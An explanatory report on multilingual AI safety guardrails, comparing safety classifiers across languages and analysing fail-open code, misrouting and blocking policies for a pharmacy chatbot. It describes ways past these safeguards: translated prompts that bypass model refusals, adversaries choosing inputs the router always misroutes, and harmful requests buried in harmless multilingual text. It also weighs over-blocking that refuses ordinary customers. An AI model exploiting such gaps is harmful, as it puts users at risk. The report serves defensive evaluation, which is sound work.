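Some of these tests contain only harmful prompts. On such a test, every "unsafe" label is correct, so F1 depends only on the share of prompts caught, R:

$$F_1=\frac{2R}{1+R},\qquad R=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

NVIDIA's model averaged 67.0 on XSafety, which consists entirely of prompts with safety problems. By this formula, it caught only about half of them. It averaged 95.4 on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, so it caught about 91% of those. These conversions are approximate because the scores are averages over several languages. Some of XSafety's prompts may also fall outside NVIDIA's definition of harm.

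A classifier that flagged every message would score 100 on a test like this but be useless to the pharmacy. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder case. The classifier Aegis-Defensive scored 67.6 on XSafety in English and 73.1 in other languages. On a dataset that also contained harmless prompts, it often flagged them when they were in uncommon languages. Its higher score outside English may therefore reflect a tendency to flag text in uncommon languages whether or not it is harmful.

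### Languages missing from the training text

Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of training languages and tested the resulting models on 17 languages. The table gives harmful F1 on two sets of prompts:

| Training languages | CultureGuard prompts | PolyGuard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| 4 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| 6 | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| 9 | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| 12 | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Adding Arabic and Japanese, the second pair of languages, helped far more than any later addition. The researchers conclude that training on a moderately varied set of languages lets the model recognise harm in languages it wasn't trained on.

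However, these averages include the training languages. The nine-language model was trained on nine of the 17, on which it scored 85.15 on the CultureGuard prompts. Its average over all 17 was 84.95. If both figures describe the same version of the model, its average on the eight unseen languages was

$$\frac{17\times 84.95-9\times 85.15}{8}\approx 84.7$$

That is within half a point of its score on the training languages, which supports the researchers' conclusion for the eight languages they tested: Italian, Korean, Dutch, Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. The other prompt set adds Polish, Russian and Swedish.

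All of these languages have plenty of text on the web, so Llama 3.1 had probably learned a good deal about them before NVIDIA trained it to recognise harm. Galician would probably benefit too because it is close to Spanish and Portuguese, but we can't assume the same for Somali.

### Mixed text

A multilingual classifier can process the English and Hindi words in "Please tell me which branch is open kal subah tak" together, without first choosing one language for the sentence. This removes the language detector's main problem with mixed text, but the classifier must still handle both languages well enough to detect harmful content.

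The 2024 benchmark tested four classifiers that are now old. Yang and colleagues used MultiJail prompts in English, in other single languages and in mixed versions that GPT-4 had written by combining translations of the same prompt. The figures are F1 scores:

| Classifier | English | Other single languages | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 94.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
| MD-Judge | 92.3 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
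| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

All four classifiers did worse on mixed prompts than on English ones, which the paper presents as a significant drop. But only Llama Guard 3 did worse on mixed prompts than on prompts in a single non-English language, and by less than two points. MD-Judge did much better on mixed prompts than on single non-English ones, perhaps because the mixed prompts contained some words in languages it knew well. The classifiers' main weakness was therefore text outside English, and mixing languages added little further difficulty.

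Several of the same researchers later built a classifier of their own. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write a short explanation before its verdict. They trained it on English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, first with plain translations and later with versions that included more slang and local references. They then compared it with five other classifiers on mixed MultiJail prompts. The last two columns convert the F1 scores into approximate percentages of harmful prompts missed, on the assumption that the test contained only harmful prompts:

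| Classifier | English F1 | Mixed F1 | English missed | Mixed missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.7 | 3% | 6% |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 93.0 | 9% | 13% |
| WildGuard | 95.2 | 81.8 | 9% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 32% | 37% |
| DuoGuard | 90.6 | 71.2 | 17% | 45% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7 | 45.6 | 23% | 70% |

MrGuard missed the fewest prompts in both cases, although it missed nearly twice as many when the languages were mixed. GuardReasoner came second despite being trained only on English. Like MrGuard, it writes out its reasoning, which the researchers think makes a classifier more reliable on unfamiliar text. The gap between the two is small, so multilingual training may have contributed little on this test.

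The same paper also reports tests on harmful requests surrounded by harmless text in less common languages. MrGuard's F1 fell from 96.5 to 92.4, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 77.1 to 8.7. A classifier that handles sentences mixing languages can still fail badly when only a small part of a multilingual message is harmful.

None of these tests closely matches ordinary code-switching. GPT-4 wrote the mixed prompts by combining parallel translations, whereas Hindi speakers typically mix English with Hindi written in Latin letters. An operator who expects many such messages should collect examples from Hindi speakers and have them labelled.

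### Explanations and verdicts

MrGuard uses papluca's transformer detector during training to check whether each explanation is in the same language as the prompt, and rewards the model if it is. As in NeMo Guardrails, a wrong language label affects the language of the output but has little influence on the safety verdict. Without this reward, F1 rose slightly on two of three datasets, but most of the explanations were in English.

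The reward system also penalises verdicts in the wrong format, a mistake the researchers found to be common when a model writes in several languages. The same mistake could affect NeMo Guardrails, because NVIDIA's general-purpose parser, which converts the safety model's output into a decision, looks for the English words "safe", "unsafe", "yes" and "no". An operator who installs a different safety model should confirm that it gives its verdict in English even when the customer writes in Thai.

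Classifiers that write explanations can also run out of tokens before they give a verdict. NVIDIA's default limit is 1,024 tokens. If the model uses them all on reasoning, it can return an empty answer, which the parser typically treats as unsafe, so the check fails closed. Words in uncommon languages usually take more tokens, so a model that reasons in the customer's language may reach the limit more often in those languages. Customers who use them would then get more unjustified refusals.

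### Southeast Asian languages

An operator who knows which languages its users write in can train a classifier on them. Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, did this for English and nine languages of Southeast Asia: Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They collected 29,604 English prompts and translated them with Google's service. Before training their own classifier, they measured how many unsafe prompts existing ones caught:

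| Classifier | English | The nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.8% | 49.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | About 45% | About 45% |

Llama Guard 3 8B scored nine points lower outside English, but it also missed two fifths of the English prompts. The paper also reports an 18-point drop, to 41.0%, on jailbreak prompts. That drop compares ordinary unsafe prompts in English with jailbreaks in all ten languages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of language.

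Shan and colleagues built SEALGuard from SeaLLM, a seven-billion-parameter language model for the region. They tested the model with and without safety training, and also with NeMo Guardrails wrapped around it:

| Version of SeaLLM 7B | Unsafe prompts caught | "Unsafe" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 15.1% | 89.5% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 49.9% | 77.2% |
| With safety training (SEALGuard) | 97.2% | 98.9% |

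SeaLLM already supported all ten languages, yet without safety training it caught only 15% of the unsafe prompts, so understanding a language evidently isn't enough to recognize unsafe prompts in it. The middle row also indicates how much NeMo Guardrails depends on the model an operator installs in it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of SeaLLM, it caught 89.5% of unsafe prompts, but only 34.9% of the prompts it labeled "unsafe" actually were. Flagging every prompt would have raised that figure slightly, to about 36%, the share of test prompts that were unsafe. These figures imply that it flagged about 96% of the safe prompts.

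SEALGuard's 97% probably overstates how well it would do in a real service. The safe prompts all came from one dataset of ordinary instructions and the unsafe ones came from others, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the style of each source as well as the harm. The researchers made sure that translations of the same prompt didn't appear in both the training and test data, but this doesn't remove differences in style. The training data also covered all ten test languages, so the result gives no evidence about languages it wasn't trained on.

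### From detection errors to classification errors

A single multilingual classifier prevents misrouting, but it may be less accurate in each language than a specialised one. Suppose that separate English and Spanish classifiers each catch 95% of harmful messages in their own language and 50% in the other, while a multilingual classifier catches 90% in both. If the detector is right with probability r, a router catches

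$$0.95r+0.50(1-r)$$

The two designs catch the same share when r is about 0.89. With a detector that is 99% accurate on full sentences, the router catches 94.6%, more than the multilingual classifier. At Lingua's 74% accuracy on single German words, the router's share falls to 83.3%, below the classifier's. The percentages for the classifiers are invented, but the example shows why a multilingual classifier is most attractive for short, mixed or otherwise doubtful messages.

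Uncommon languages remain a problem. A classifier can return a verdict on Somali text without having "Somali" on a list, but the verdict is unreliable unless the classifier has learned enough Somali. It also can't return "unknown language", so a harmful question it couldn't process correctly can get the same "safe" verdict as a harmless one.

Claimed language coverage doesn't show how well a guardrail works in each language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that PolyGuard's developers claim coverage of 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's claim 119, and that the training data relies substantially on machine translation from English. Most of the evaluations above also use translated prompts. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which English-centred guardrails had sharply lower F1 scores on prompts fully adapted to African languages. Good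 results on translated text may therefore overstate how well a guardrail would handle what a Somali customer writes.

### Studies of the models behind the guardrails

Two larger projects measured safety across languages, but both tested language models' own answers, not guardrails. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses "guardrails" in its title to mean a model's own tendency to refuse. The researchers gave MultiJail's 315 harmful prompts, in each of ten languages, to 61 configurations of models from five developers. They ran every prompt ten times, producing about 1.9 million answers, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each was safe.

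They expected models to be less safe in languages with little training text. Many GPT configurations fit this expectation, giving unsafe answers most often in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations gave more unsafe answers in English than in low-resource languages. Across all Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how randomly it chooses words. The 22 configurations here are all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two for Claude. Most models had four settings each, so the 22 probably represent six or seven of the 16 underlying models. In a second test with XSafety prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but with eight GPT configurations in place of eight of the Grok ones. The choice of prompts therefore affects which models show the pattern.

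Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of unsafe answers. They estimated the chance that model j answers prompt i safely in language L as

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\bigl(\alpha_i[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\bigr)$$

Here σ converts any number into a probability, θ is the model's general safety, δ adjusts it for the language, β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

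For example, with α = 1, θ = 3 and β = 0.5, the chance of a safe answer in English is about 92%. If δ = −0.3, γ = 0.4 and τ = 0.8 in Swahili, the chance falls to 73%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations had a large effect.

The second project is from Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data and therefore has a commercial interest in the problem. MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer Across Languages* describes tests of ten models in 79 languages, with 210,000 model-prompt combinations, or about 266 prompts per model in each language if spread evenly. Welo Data (2025) reports that unsafe answers in the hate and discrimination category rose from below 10% in English to 40–50% in several low-resource languages. The largest increases were in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan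 families.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) focuses on whether models answer translated prompts that they refuse in English. Results from 2026, probably from the same project, show mean bypass rates between 21.9% and 44.4% for ten models in 79 languages. A bypass here is an unsafe answer to a translated prompt that received a safe answer in English.

### Why the results seem to disagree

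Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of all answers in each language that were unsafe, so English could come out better or worse than the others. The bypass rate includes only prompts that were safe in English and counts failures on them in other languages, so it can't show that a model is less safe in English.

Both measures can describe the same model. Suppose it gives unsafe answers to 220 of 1,000 prompts in English and 123 in Bengali, close to Grok's rates, with 63 prompts getting unsafe answers in both languages. Then 60 of the 780 prompts it answers safely in English get unsafe answers in Bengali, a bypass rate of 7.7%. In the opposite direction, 157 of the 877 prompts it answers safely in Bengali get unsafe answers in English, a rate of 17.9%. Reporting only the 7.7% would suggest that translation weakens the model's safety, even though the model is safer in Bengali overall.

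Chance can also produce bypasses. If a model gives an unsafe answer to any harmful prompt 20% of the time, regardless of language, then 20% of the prompts it first answers safely will get an unsafe answer on a second attempt. Repeating the English prompt would produce the same "bypass rate" as translating it. Comparing the results from translated prompts with those from repeated English prompts would show how much of the rate comes from language.

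The projects also cover different languages and models. MultiJail's least common languages include Swahili and Javanese, which have tens of millions of speakers, while Welo Data's 79 languages probably include many with far less text for models to learn from. Zhang and colleagues tested models from five developers, and the 16 Grok configurations made up over a quarter of the test.

A model can also look safe in a language because it doesn't understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Aya 101's rate of unsafe answers was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but attributes this to the model's very poor understanding of Yoruba. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem in Grok and found that only 2.2% of its answers showed that it hadn't understood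 the request. After they corrected for this, Grok was still six to nine points less safe in English than in the low-resource languages.

Smaller tests also give mixed results. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 of its 375 answers in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. Joshi and colleagues tested the same model on other prompts and found a smaller gap, with 4.4% of answers unsafe in English and an average of 6.4% in the other eight languages. Of the 17 configurations in their test, 16 were less safe outside English and one, Gemma 3 27B, was safer.

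For the pharmacy, a harmful answer gets through when the guardrail misses the request, the language model complies and any check on the reply fails. If the guardrail misses half of harmful Somali requests and the model complies with 10% of those, 5% of harmful Somali requests lead to a harmful answer before any reply check. As with X-Guard, a newer language model with better Somali could add to the risk. If it complied with 30% of the missed requests, the figure would rise to 15%. Testing the guardrail and the model together on requests written by Somali speakers would measure this risk directly.

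## When the language is unknown: passing, blocking or checking anyway

NeMo Guardrails checks a message regardless of its language label. A guardrail that needs the label first must pass the message, block it or check it some other way when it has no usable label. Some services return an error instead of a guess, which leaves that choice to the programmer whose code calls them.

### Services that return an error

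Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity, insults, threats and similar qualities. The caller can name the comment's language or let Perspective detect it. According to Google's *Class AnalyzeCommentRequest*, the server returns an error if detection fails or if any named or detected language is unsupported. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, but not Galician or Somali.

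Forum operators have logged such errors for the codes "la" (Latin) and "und" (undetermined). Few people write forum posts in Latin, so the "la" errors more likely came from short posts or placeholder text that the detector mislabelled.

Perspective used to be more lenient. According to older documentation kept by Debian, it checked a text in every supported language the caller named, and returned an error only if none were supported. The newer rule prevents a partial check from being mistaken for a complete one. Mixed text may still be only partly checked when the caller names no language, because Google's client code shows that Perspective then picks its scoring model from the first detected language. The response lists both the detected languages and the one used, so the caller can at least compare them.

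Amazon Comprehend, AWS's text-analysis service, requires a language code with every *DetectToxicContent* request. The field accepts 12 codes, but the toxicity check supports only English, and the service has an UnsupportedLanguageException error for text it can't process. The pharmacy would need its own detector to fill in the code. If that detector labelled a Galician question English, a service that relied only on that code would return an ordinary toxicity score instead of an error.

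langdetect raises an exception, a signal that stops a program unless other code handles it, when a text has no usable letters. In the answers to a question from user7140275, in *error using langdetect in python no features in text*, programmers reproduce it with a full stop, a space and the digit 5, and report it for text that contains only a web address. A customer who answers "How many boxes?" with "5" would trigger it.

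### Catching the error and continuing

Programmers usually catch exceptions so that one odd message doesn't bring down the whole service. A careless version looks like this:

```python
harmful = False
try:
    language = detect(message)
    harmful = classifiers[language].judge(message)
except Exception:
    log("language check failed")
if not harmful:
    send_to_model(message)
```

The code labels the message harmless by default. If `detect` raises an exception, the program skips the classifier, writes a log entry and sends the message to the language model. The guardrail therefore fails open, although the code contains no explicit instruction to let unchecked text through.

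The same lines contain a second fault. langdetect supports Somali, so it may label a Somali message correctly. But if the operator has no Somali classifier, looking one up raises a different exception, which `except Exception` also catches. If the code caught only langdetect's own exception, the missing classifier would cause a visible crash. A safer design starts with the result set to "not checked" and changes it only when a classifier returns a verdict. The programmer then has to decide what to do with messages that remain unchecked, such as "5".

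The answers to user7140275 are meant for labelling rows in a spreadsheet, and several would be unsafe in a guardrail. One catches every exception and skips the row. Another runs the detector only on texts longer than 50 characters, which would exclude the 36-character question about the pharmacy's opening hours. A third runs it only if the text contains a letter from a to z. In a guardrail, that test would skip every message written wholly in Arabic, Devanagari or Thai script, without raising an exception to log.

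Skipping language detection is harmless when there is no text to check. *Jj/1798 languages warning (#1805)*, a change to the document-processing library unstructured, skips detection for empty strings to remove langdetect's warning. Doing the same for text with content is dangerous.

An error that the code catches can look the same as a clean result. The developer tankerkiller125, who wrote a Perspective extension for the forum software Flarum, found that failed requests left the toxicity scores unset because the error handling didn't cover enough of the code. After a fix was released, a user reported that the extension flagged nothing and showed no errors. The fix may not have been the cause, since the user had also turned off the experimental models and wondered whether the test posts were too mild. The user couldn't tell from the screen whether Perspective had given the posts low scores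 or no scores.

Slow answers cause the same problem. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes a plugin that rejects comments scoring above 0.8 for toxicity, but skips the analysis if Perspective takes longer than a set time, 300 milliseconds by default. A moderator can remove a bad comment later, but a chat assistant may have answered a harmful request before anyone reviews it.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another service. A website that ignores every Perspective error and publishes the comment anyway could start publishing all its comments unchecked in January 2027, with no sign of the change on the page.

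### Deciding before the failure

Some guardrails let the operator choose what happens after a failure. PyPI's *Failure Intelligence Engine (FIE)* describes an open-source guardrail that Ayush Singh builds and maintains alone. It mainly checks for attempts to manipulate a language model. Each prompt goes through 12 layers in parallel, one of which handles languages other than English.

Singh recommends setting `FIE_SCAN_FAILURE_MODE` to "closed" in production so that FIE blocks a prompt when the scanner fails. This implies that without this setting, FIE forwards the prompt unscanned. FIE sends borderline prompts to Llama Guard and blocks them if Llama Guard is unavailable.

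FIE's results also include a `degraded_layers` field, which lists the layers that timed out or returned an error. If the multilingual layer is on the list, a verdict of "no attack" on a Spanish prompt is much less reliable than usual. In Singh's tests, FIE caught 25% of non-English attacks without that layer and 100% with it. The sample may have been only 14 attacks, since PyPI's list of Singh's projects gives the multilingual result as 14 out of 14. A scanner that catches 81% of such attacks on average would catch all 14 about one time in 20.

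Partial failures can be a routine part of operation. Unless the operator warms FIE up beforehand, it loads its models during the first scan, which takes about ten seconds and runs with reduced coverage. According to PyPI, the operator can also switch FIE from blocking to warning while it is running, which helps when false alarms are turning customers away. FIE stores this choice in a database, so the guardrail will probably stay in warning mode after a restart unless someone switches it back.

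*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a stricter system, which checks what programmers send to coding assistants for confidential data. It blocks the prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns an unreadable answer, can't be reached or gives a decision the program doesn't recognise. The paper justifies this by arguing that a missed leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. That reasoning applies less well to a pharmacy, where the blocked message could be an urgent question about a child's dose.

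Mastra has one setting for messages in languages the operator hasn't accepted and another for failed calls to the model that detects the language. Both include an option called "warn". A developer could set the first to "block" and the second to "warn". If German wasn't an accepted language, the filter would then normally block a German message, but if the model call failed, it would log the failure and let the message through.

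The table compares these systems with the three from earlier sections.

| System | No confident label | Unsupported or unaccepted language | The check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Error if detection fails | Error | Calling code decides |
| Comprehend | Caller must name a language | Exception | Calling code decides |
| LLM Guard | Passes | Passes unless the top label is confident and disallowed | Calling code decides |
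| X-Guard | Acts on langdetect's label | Translates unless the label is English | Depends on how the code handles langdetect's exception |
| NeMo Guardrails | Runs the safety model | Runs the safety model; refuses in English | Usually blocks if the safety model's answer is empty |
| Mastra | Takes no action | Translates, blocks or logs, as configured | "warn" passes, "strict" blocks |
| FIE | Runs its layers | Runs its layers | Passes or blocks, as configured; lists failed layers |

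### What misrouting costs

All the figures in this calculation and the next are invented for illustration. Suppose a router's classifiers miss 5% of harmful text when the text reaches the right one and 60% when it reaches the wrong one. If the router sends a share m of harmful texts to the wrong classifier, the share that gets through is

$$M=0.05(1-m)+0.60m=0.05+0.55m$$

| Inputs | Misrouted | Harmful text that gets through | Misrouted texts among those |
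|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 1% | 5.6% | 11% |
| Short strings | 20% | 16% | 75% |
| Inputs chosen to be misrouted | 100% | 60% | 100% |

When 1% of texts were misrouted, most of the missed texts had gone to the right classifier, so improving the classifiers would help more than improving the detector. For short strings, improving the detector would help more.

This is hard to see in an overall average. If 95% of harmful messages are full sentences and 5% are short strings, the router misroutes just under 2% of all harmful messages, and 6.1% get through. An operator who sees 98% routing accuracy might reasonably think the detector is good enough.

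But someone who wants a harmful answer isn't a random customer. Such a person can try several kinds of input and keep to one that the router always gets wrong, which raises the share that gets through to 60%. Improving the detector on full sentences would raise average accuracy and leave that 60% unchanged. If a class of input c makes up a share w of ordinary traffic and has a miss rate M, the two measures are

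$$\text{average}=\sum_c w_c M_c,\qquad \text{worst case}=\max_c M_c$$

A guardrail's average performance describes what happens to ordinary users. To defend against an adversary, the operator needs to know how the guardrail performs on the class of input it handles worst, even if that class is rare in the logs.

The worst case can also overstate the danger. A one-word message is easy to misroute but rarely contains a complete harmful request, and the language model may not understand a language that the detector fails to recognise. Sometimes the wrong classifier still gives the right answer. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, tested a router that should have sent 322 non-English items to a multilingual model but sent nine of them, all Turkish, to an English model. Both models got all nine right, so the routing errors did not affect the results.

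Nine items are too few to show that misrouting is generally harmless. Over the whole set, the English model was about 16 points less accurate than the routed system. An operator can replace the invented 60% with a measured figure by sending harmful test messages to the wrong classifier and counting how many it misses.

### What blocking costs

Suppose the pharmacy receives a million harmless messages, and the detector gives no clear label for 2% of them. A guardrail that fails closed blocks those 20,000 messages.

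Suppose there are also 1,000 harmful messages. If their language is unclear as often as that of the harmless ones, blocking unclear text stops 20 of them and blocks 1,000 harmless messages for each one it stops. If people with harmful requests deliberately write unclear text, and half of their messages have no clear label, blocking stops 500. The ratio falls to 40 harmless messages for each harmful one, but the guardrail still blocks 20,000 messages from ordinary customers.

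The guardrail could send the unclear messages to a second check instead. If that check wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and misses 10% of harmful ones, the three policies compare as follows:

| Policy for unclear messages | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages let through, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 500 |
| Block | 20,000 | 0 |
| Second check | 1,000 | 50 |

The second check looks good because the example gives it a low false-alarm rate. Singh reports that FIE wrongly flags about 9% of ordinary harmless prompts, which would mean 1,800 harmless messages blocked in the example. FIE flagged 53.6% of the prompts in XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that look dangerous. Questions to a pharmacy about overdoses or strong painkillers may resemble those prompts more than ordinary chat does.

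The 2% is an average. Almost all messages from English speakers might get a clear language label, while most messages from Somali speakers might not. Blocking unclear text would then make the service effectively unusable for Somali speakers.

### Always running a safety classifier

The most direct remedy is to run a multilingual safety classifier on every message, as NeMo Guardrails does. This uses some computing time on every message, including the many that a detector would have routed correctly.

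The classifier still has to understand the text. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that safety classifiers often fail to flag unsafe prompts in languages other than English. It tests them on PolyGuardPrompts, which has the same prompts in many languages, and on RTP-LX, which has real toxic prompts collected in several languages. Qwen3Guard-8B, in its "loose" setting, had an F1 of 84.1 on the first and 52.0 on the second. WildGuard's F1 fell from 76.9 to 55.2. SingGuard's own 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.4 on RTP-LX, though its developers ran the comparison. The two collections also contain different kinds of harm, so language may explain only part of the drop in the other two models' scores.

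Azure's *language support* lists eight languages in which Microsoft specifically trained and tested most of its content safety models. Microsoft says the models can work in many others with varying quality, and advises customers to do their own testing.

An operator can keep the router and add a multilingual classifier, blocking a message if either the routed classifier or the multilingual one flags it. If the multilingual classifier misses 10% of harmful text and the two classifiers' errors are independent, the combined miss rate in the earlier example is 0.5% with correct routing and 6% with wrong routing. Some messages are probably hard for both classifiers, so the real rates would be higher. This setup also blocks every harmless message that either classifier wrongly flags.

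### A separate state for "unknown"

A guardrail can treat "unknown" as a separate result, as F5's gateway does. In WProofreader's *detect language api*, a string of random letters likewise returns the language "Unknown", with a proportion of 0. The server still reports the request as successful, so the calling code has to check the returned language as well as the status.

Google's text-classification service has used both an error and a warning for unsupported languages. Google's client documentation describes the error. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.language v2.types.ClassifyTextResponse* describes the warning, a field that shows whether the service officially supports the language. When it doesn't, the service may still return a "best effort" answer. That is often better than no answer, but a programmer who ignores the field will treat the answer like any other.

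It also helps to record why there is no label:

- For text without letters, such as "5", the guardrail can skip language detection and run the safety classifier directly.
- For a short word that fits several languages, it can use the customer's earlier messages or run the classifiers for all the likely languages.
- For a long text with no clear label, which may be mixed or in an uncommon language, it can use a multilingual classifier and keep a sample for a person to review.
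- For a detector that has crashed or timed out, it can try again and alert the operator.

This remedy needs little more than some extra code and a column in the log, and it lets the operator count unclear messages. It doesn't help when the detector is confident but wrong. Developers at Wikimedia found that a search for a quotation mark on English or Japanese Wikipedia suggested a page on Hebrew Wikipedia, because the language detector had matched the punctuation more or less at random. One proposed fix was to skip language detection for short strings. A search engine can then omit the suggestion, but a guardrail must still check the text.

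### A slower check for unclear text

A second check needs to run only on messages whose language the first one can't determine. This check could be a detector better suited to that kind of text. Apache Tika switches to a separate model for texts under about 200 characters. That model uses longer letter sequences and covers only 123 languages, chosen partly because they are not too easily confused with one another. Alternatively, the guardrail can send the text to a large multilingual safety classifier without a language label.

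If the second check takes one second and 2% of messages need it, the average delay is only 20 milliseconds per message. But the affected customers wait the full second, and they are disproportionately people who write in mixed or uncommon languages.

The operator also has to plan for more unclear text than usual. If a new group of customers or a deliberate flood raises its share of messages from 2% to 20%, the second check gets ten times as many messages and may start to time out. The guardrail must then pass or block any message whose check times out. Limiting how many unclear messages one user can send in a short time would protect the check from a flood by a single user, but not from many new customers at once.

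An operator can also send a random sample of confidently labelled messages to the second check and look for disagreements, to find wrong labels assigned with high confidence. This adds little work.

### Checking the reply

The guardrail can also check the language model's reply, which works best when the reply is easier to classify than the request. If a customer mixes English with Hindi written in Latin letters and the model answers in plain English, an English classifier can judge the answer even if it couldn't judge the customer's message.

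In the earlier example, 60% of misrouted harmful requests get past the first check. If the language model complies with all of them and the reply check misses 20% of harmful answers, 12% of the misrouted harmful requests produce a harmful answer that reaches the customer. This assumes that the two checks fail independently, which may not hold. A model will often answer a Somali request in Somali, and a classifier that missed the harm in the request will probably miss it in the answer too.

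The check also has to finish before the customer gets the reply, so the assistant can't display words as the model produces them unless the guardrail checks each part first. FIE's "monitor" mode returns the answer immediately and reports problems only after the customer has received it. Its "correct" mode adds delay because it waits for the check to finish, but it can replace a wrong answer before the customer sees it.

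### Testing by length, mixture and language

A single accuracy figure is not enough to choose well between passing, blocking and checking text whose language is unknown. An operator could divide test messages by three lengths, ten main languages, and whether they mix languages, which gives 60 groups. Measuring a miss rate of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 harmful texts per group, or 28,500 in all, which is more than all but a few companies could get from native speakers.

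A smaller first round finds the worst groups. With 20 texts per group, or 1,200 in total, a classifier that misses 5% would miss about one text in a group, and one that misses 60% would miss about 12. The operator can then collect more text only for the groups with poor results. Each group also needs harmless messages, because otherwise a guardrail that blocks everything in Somali would get a perfect score for that language.

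The test should cover the whole pipeline, because an exception handler between the language detector and the safety classifier can let a message through unchecked even when both components work correctly. To test this error handling, the operator can send a message with no letters, send one in a language that has no classifier, remove the detector's model file and force the safety classifier to time out. These tests need no native speakers and can run automatically before every release.
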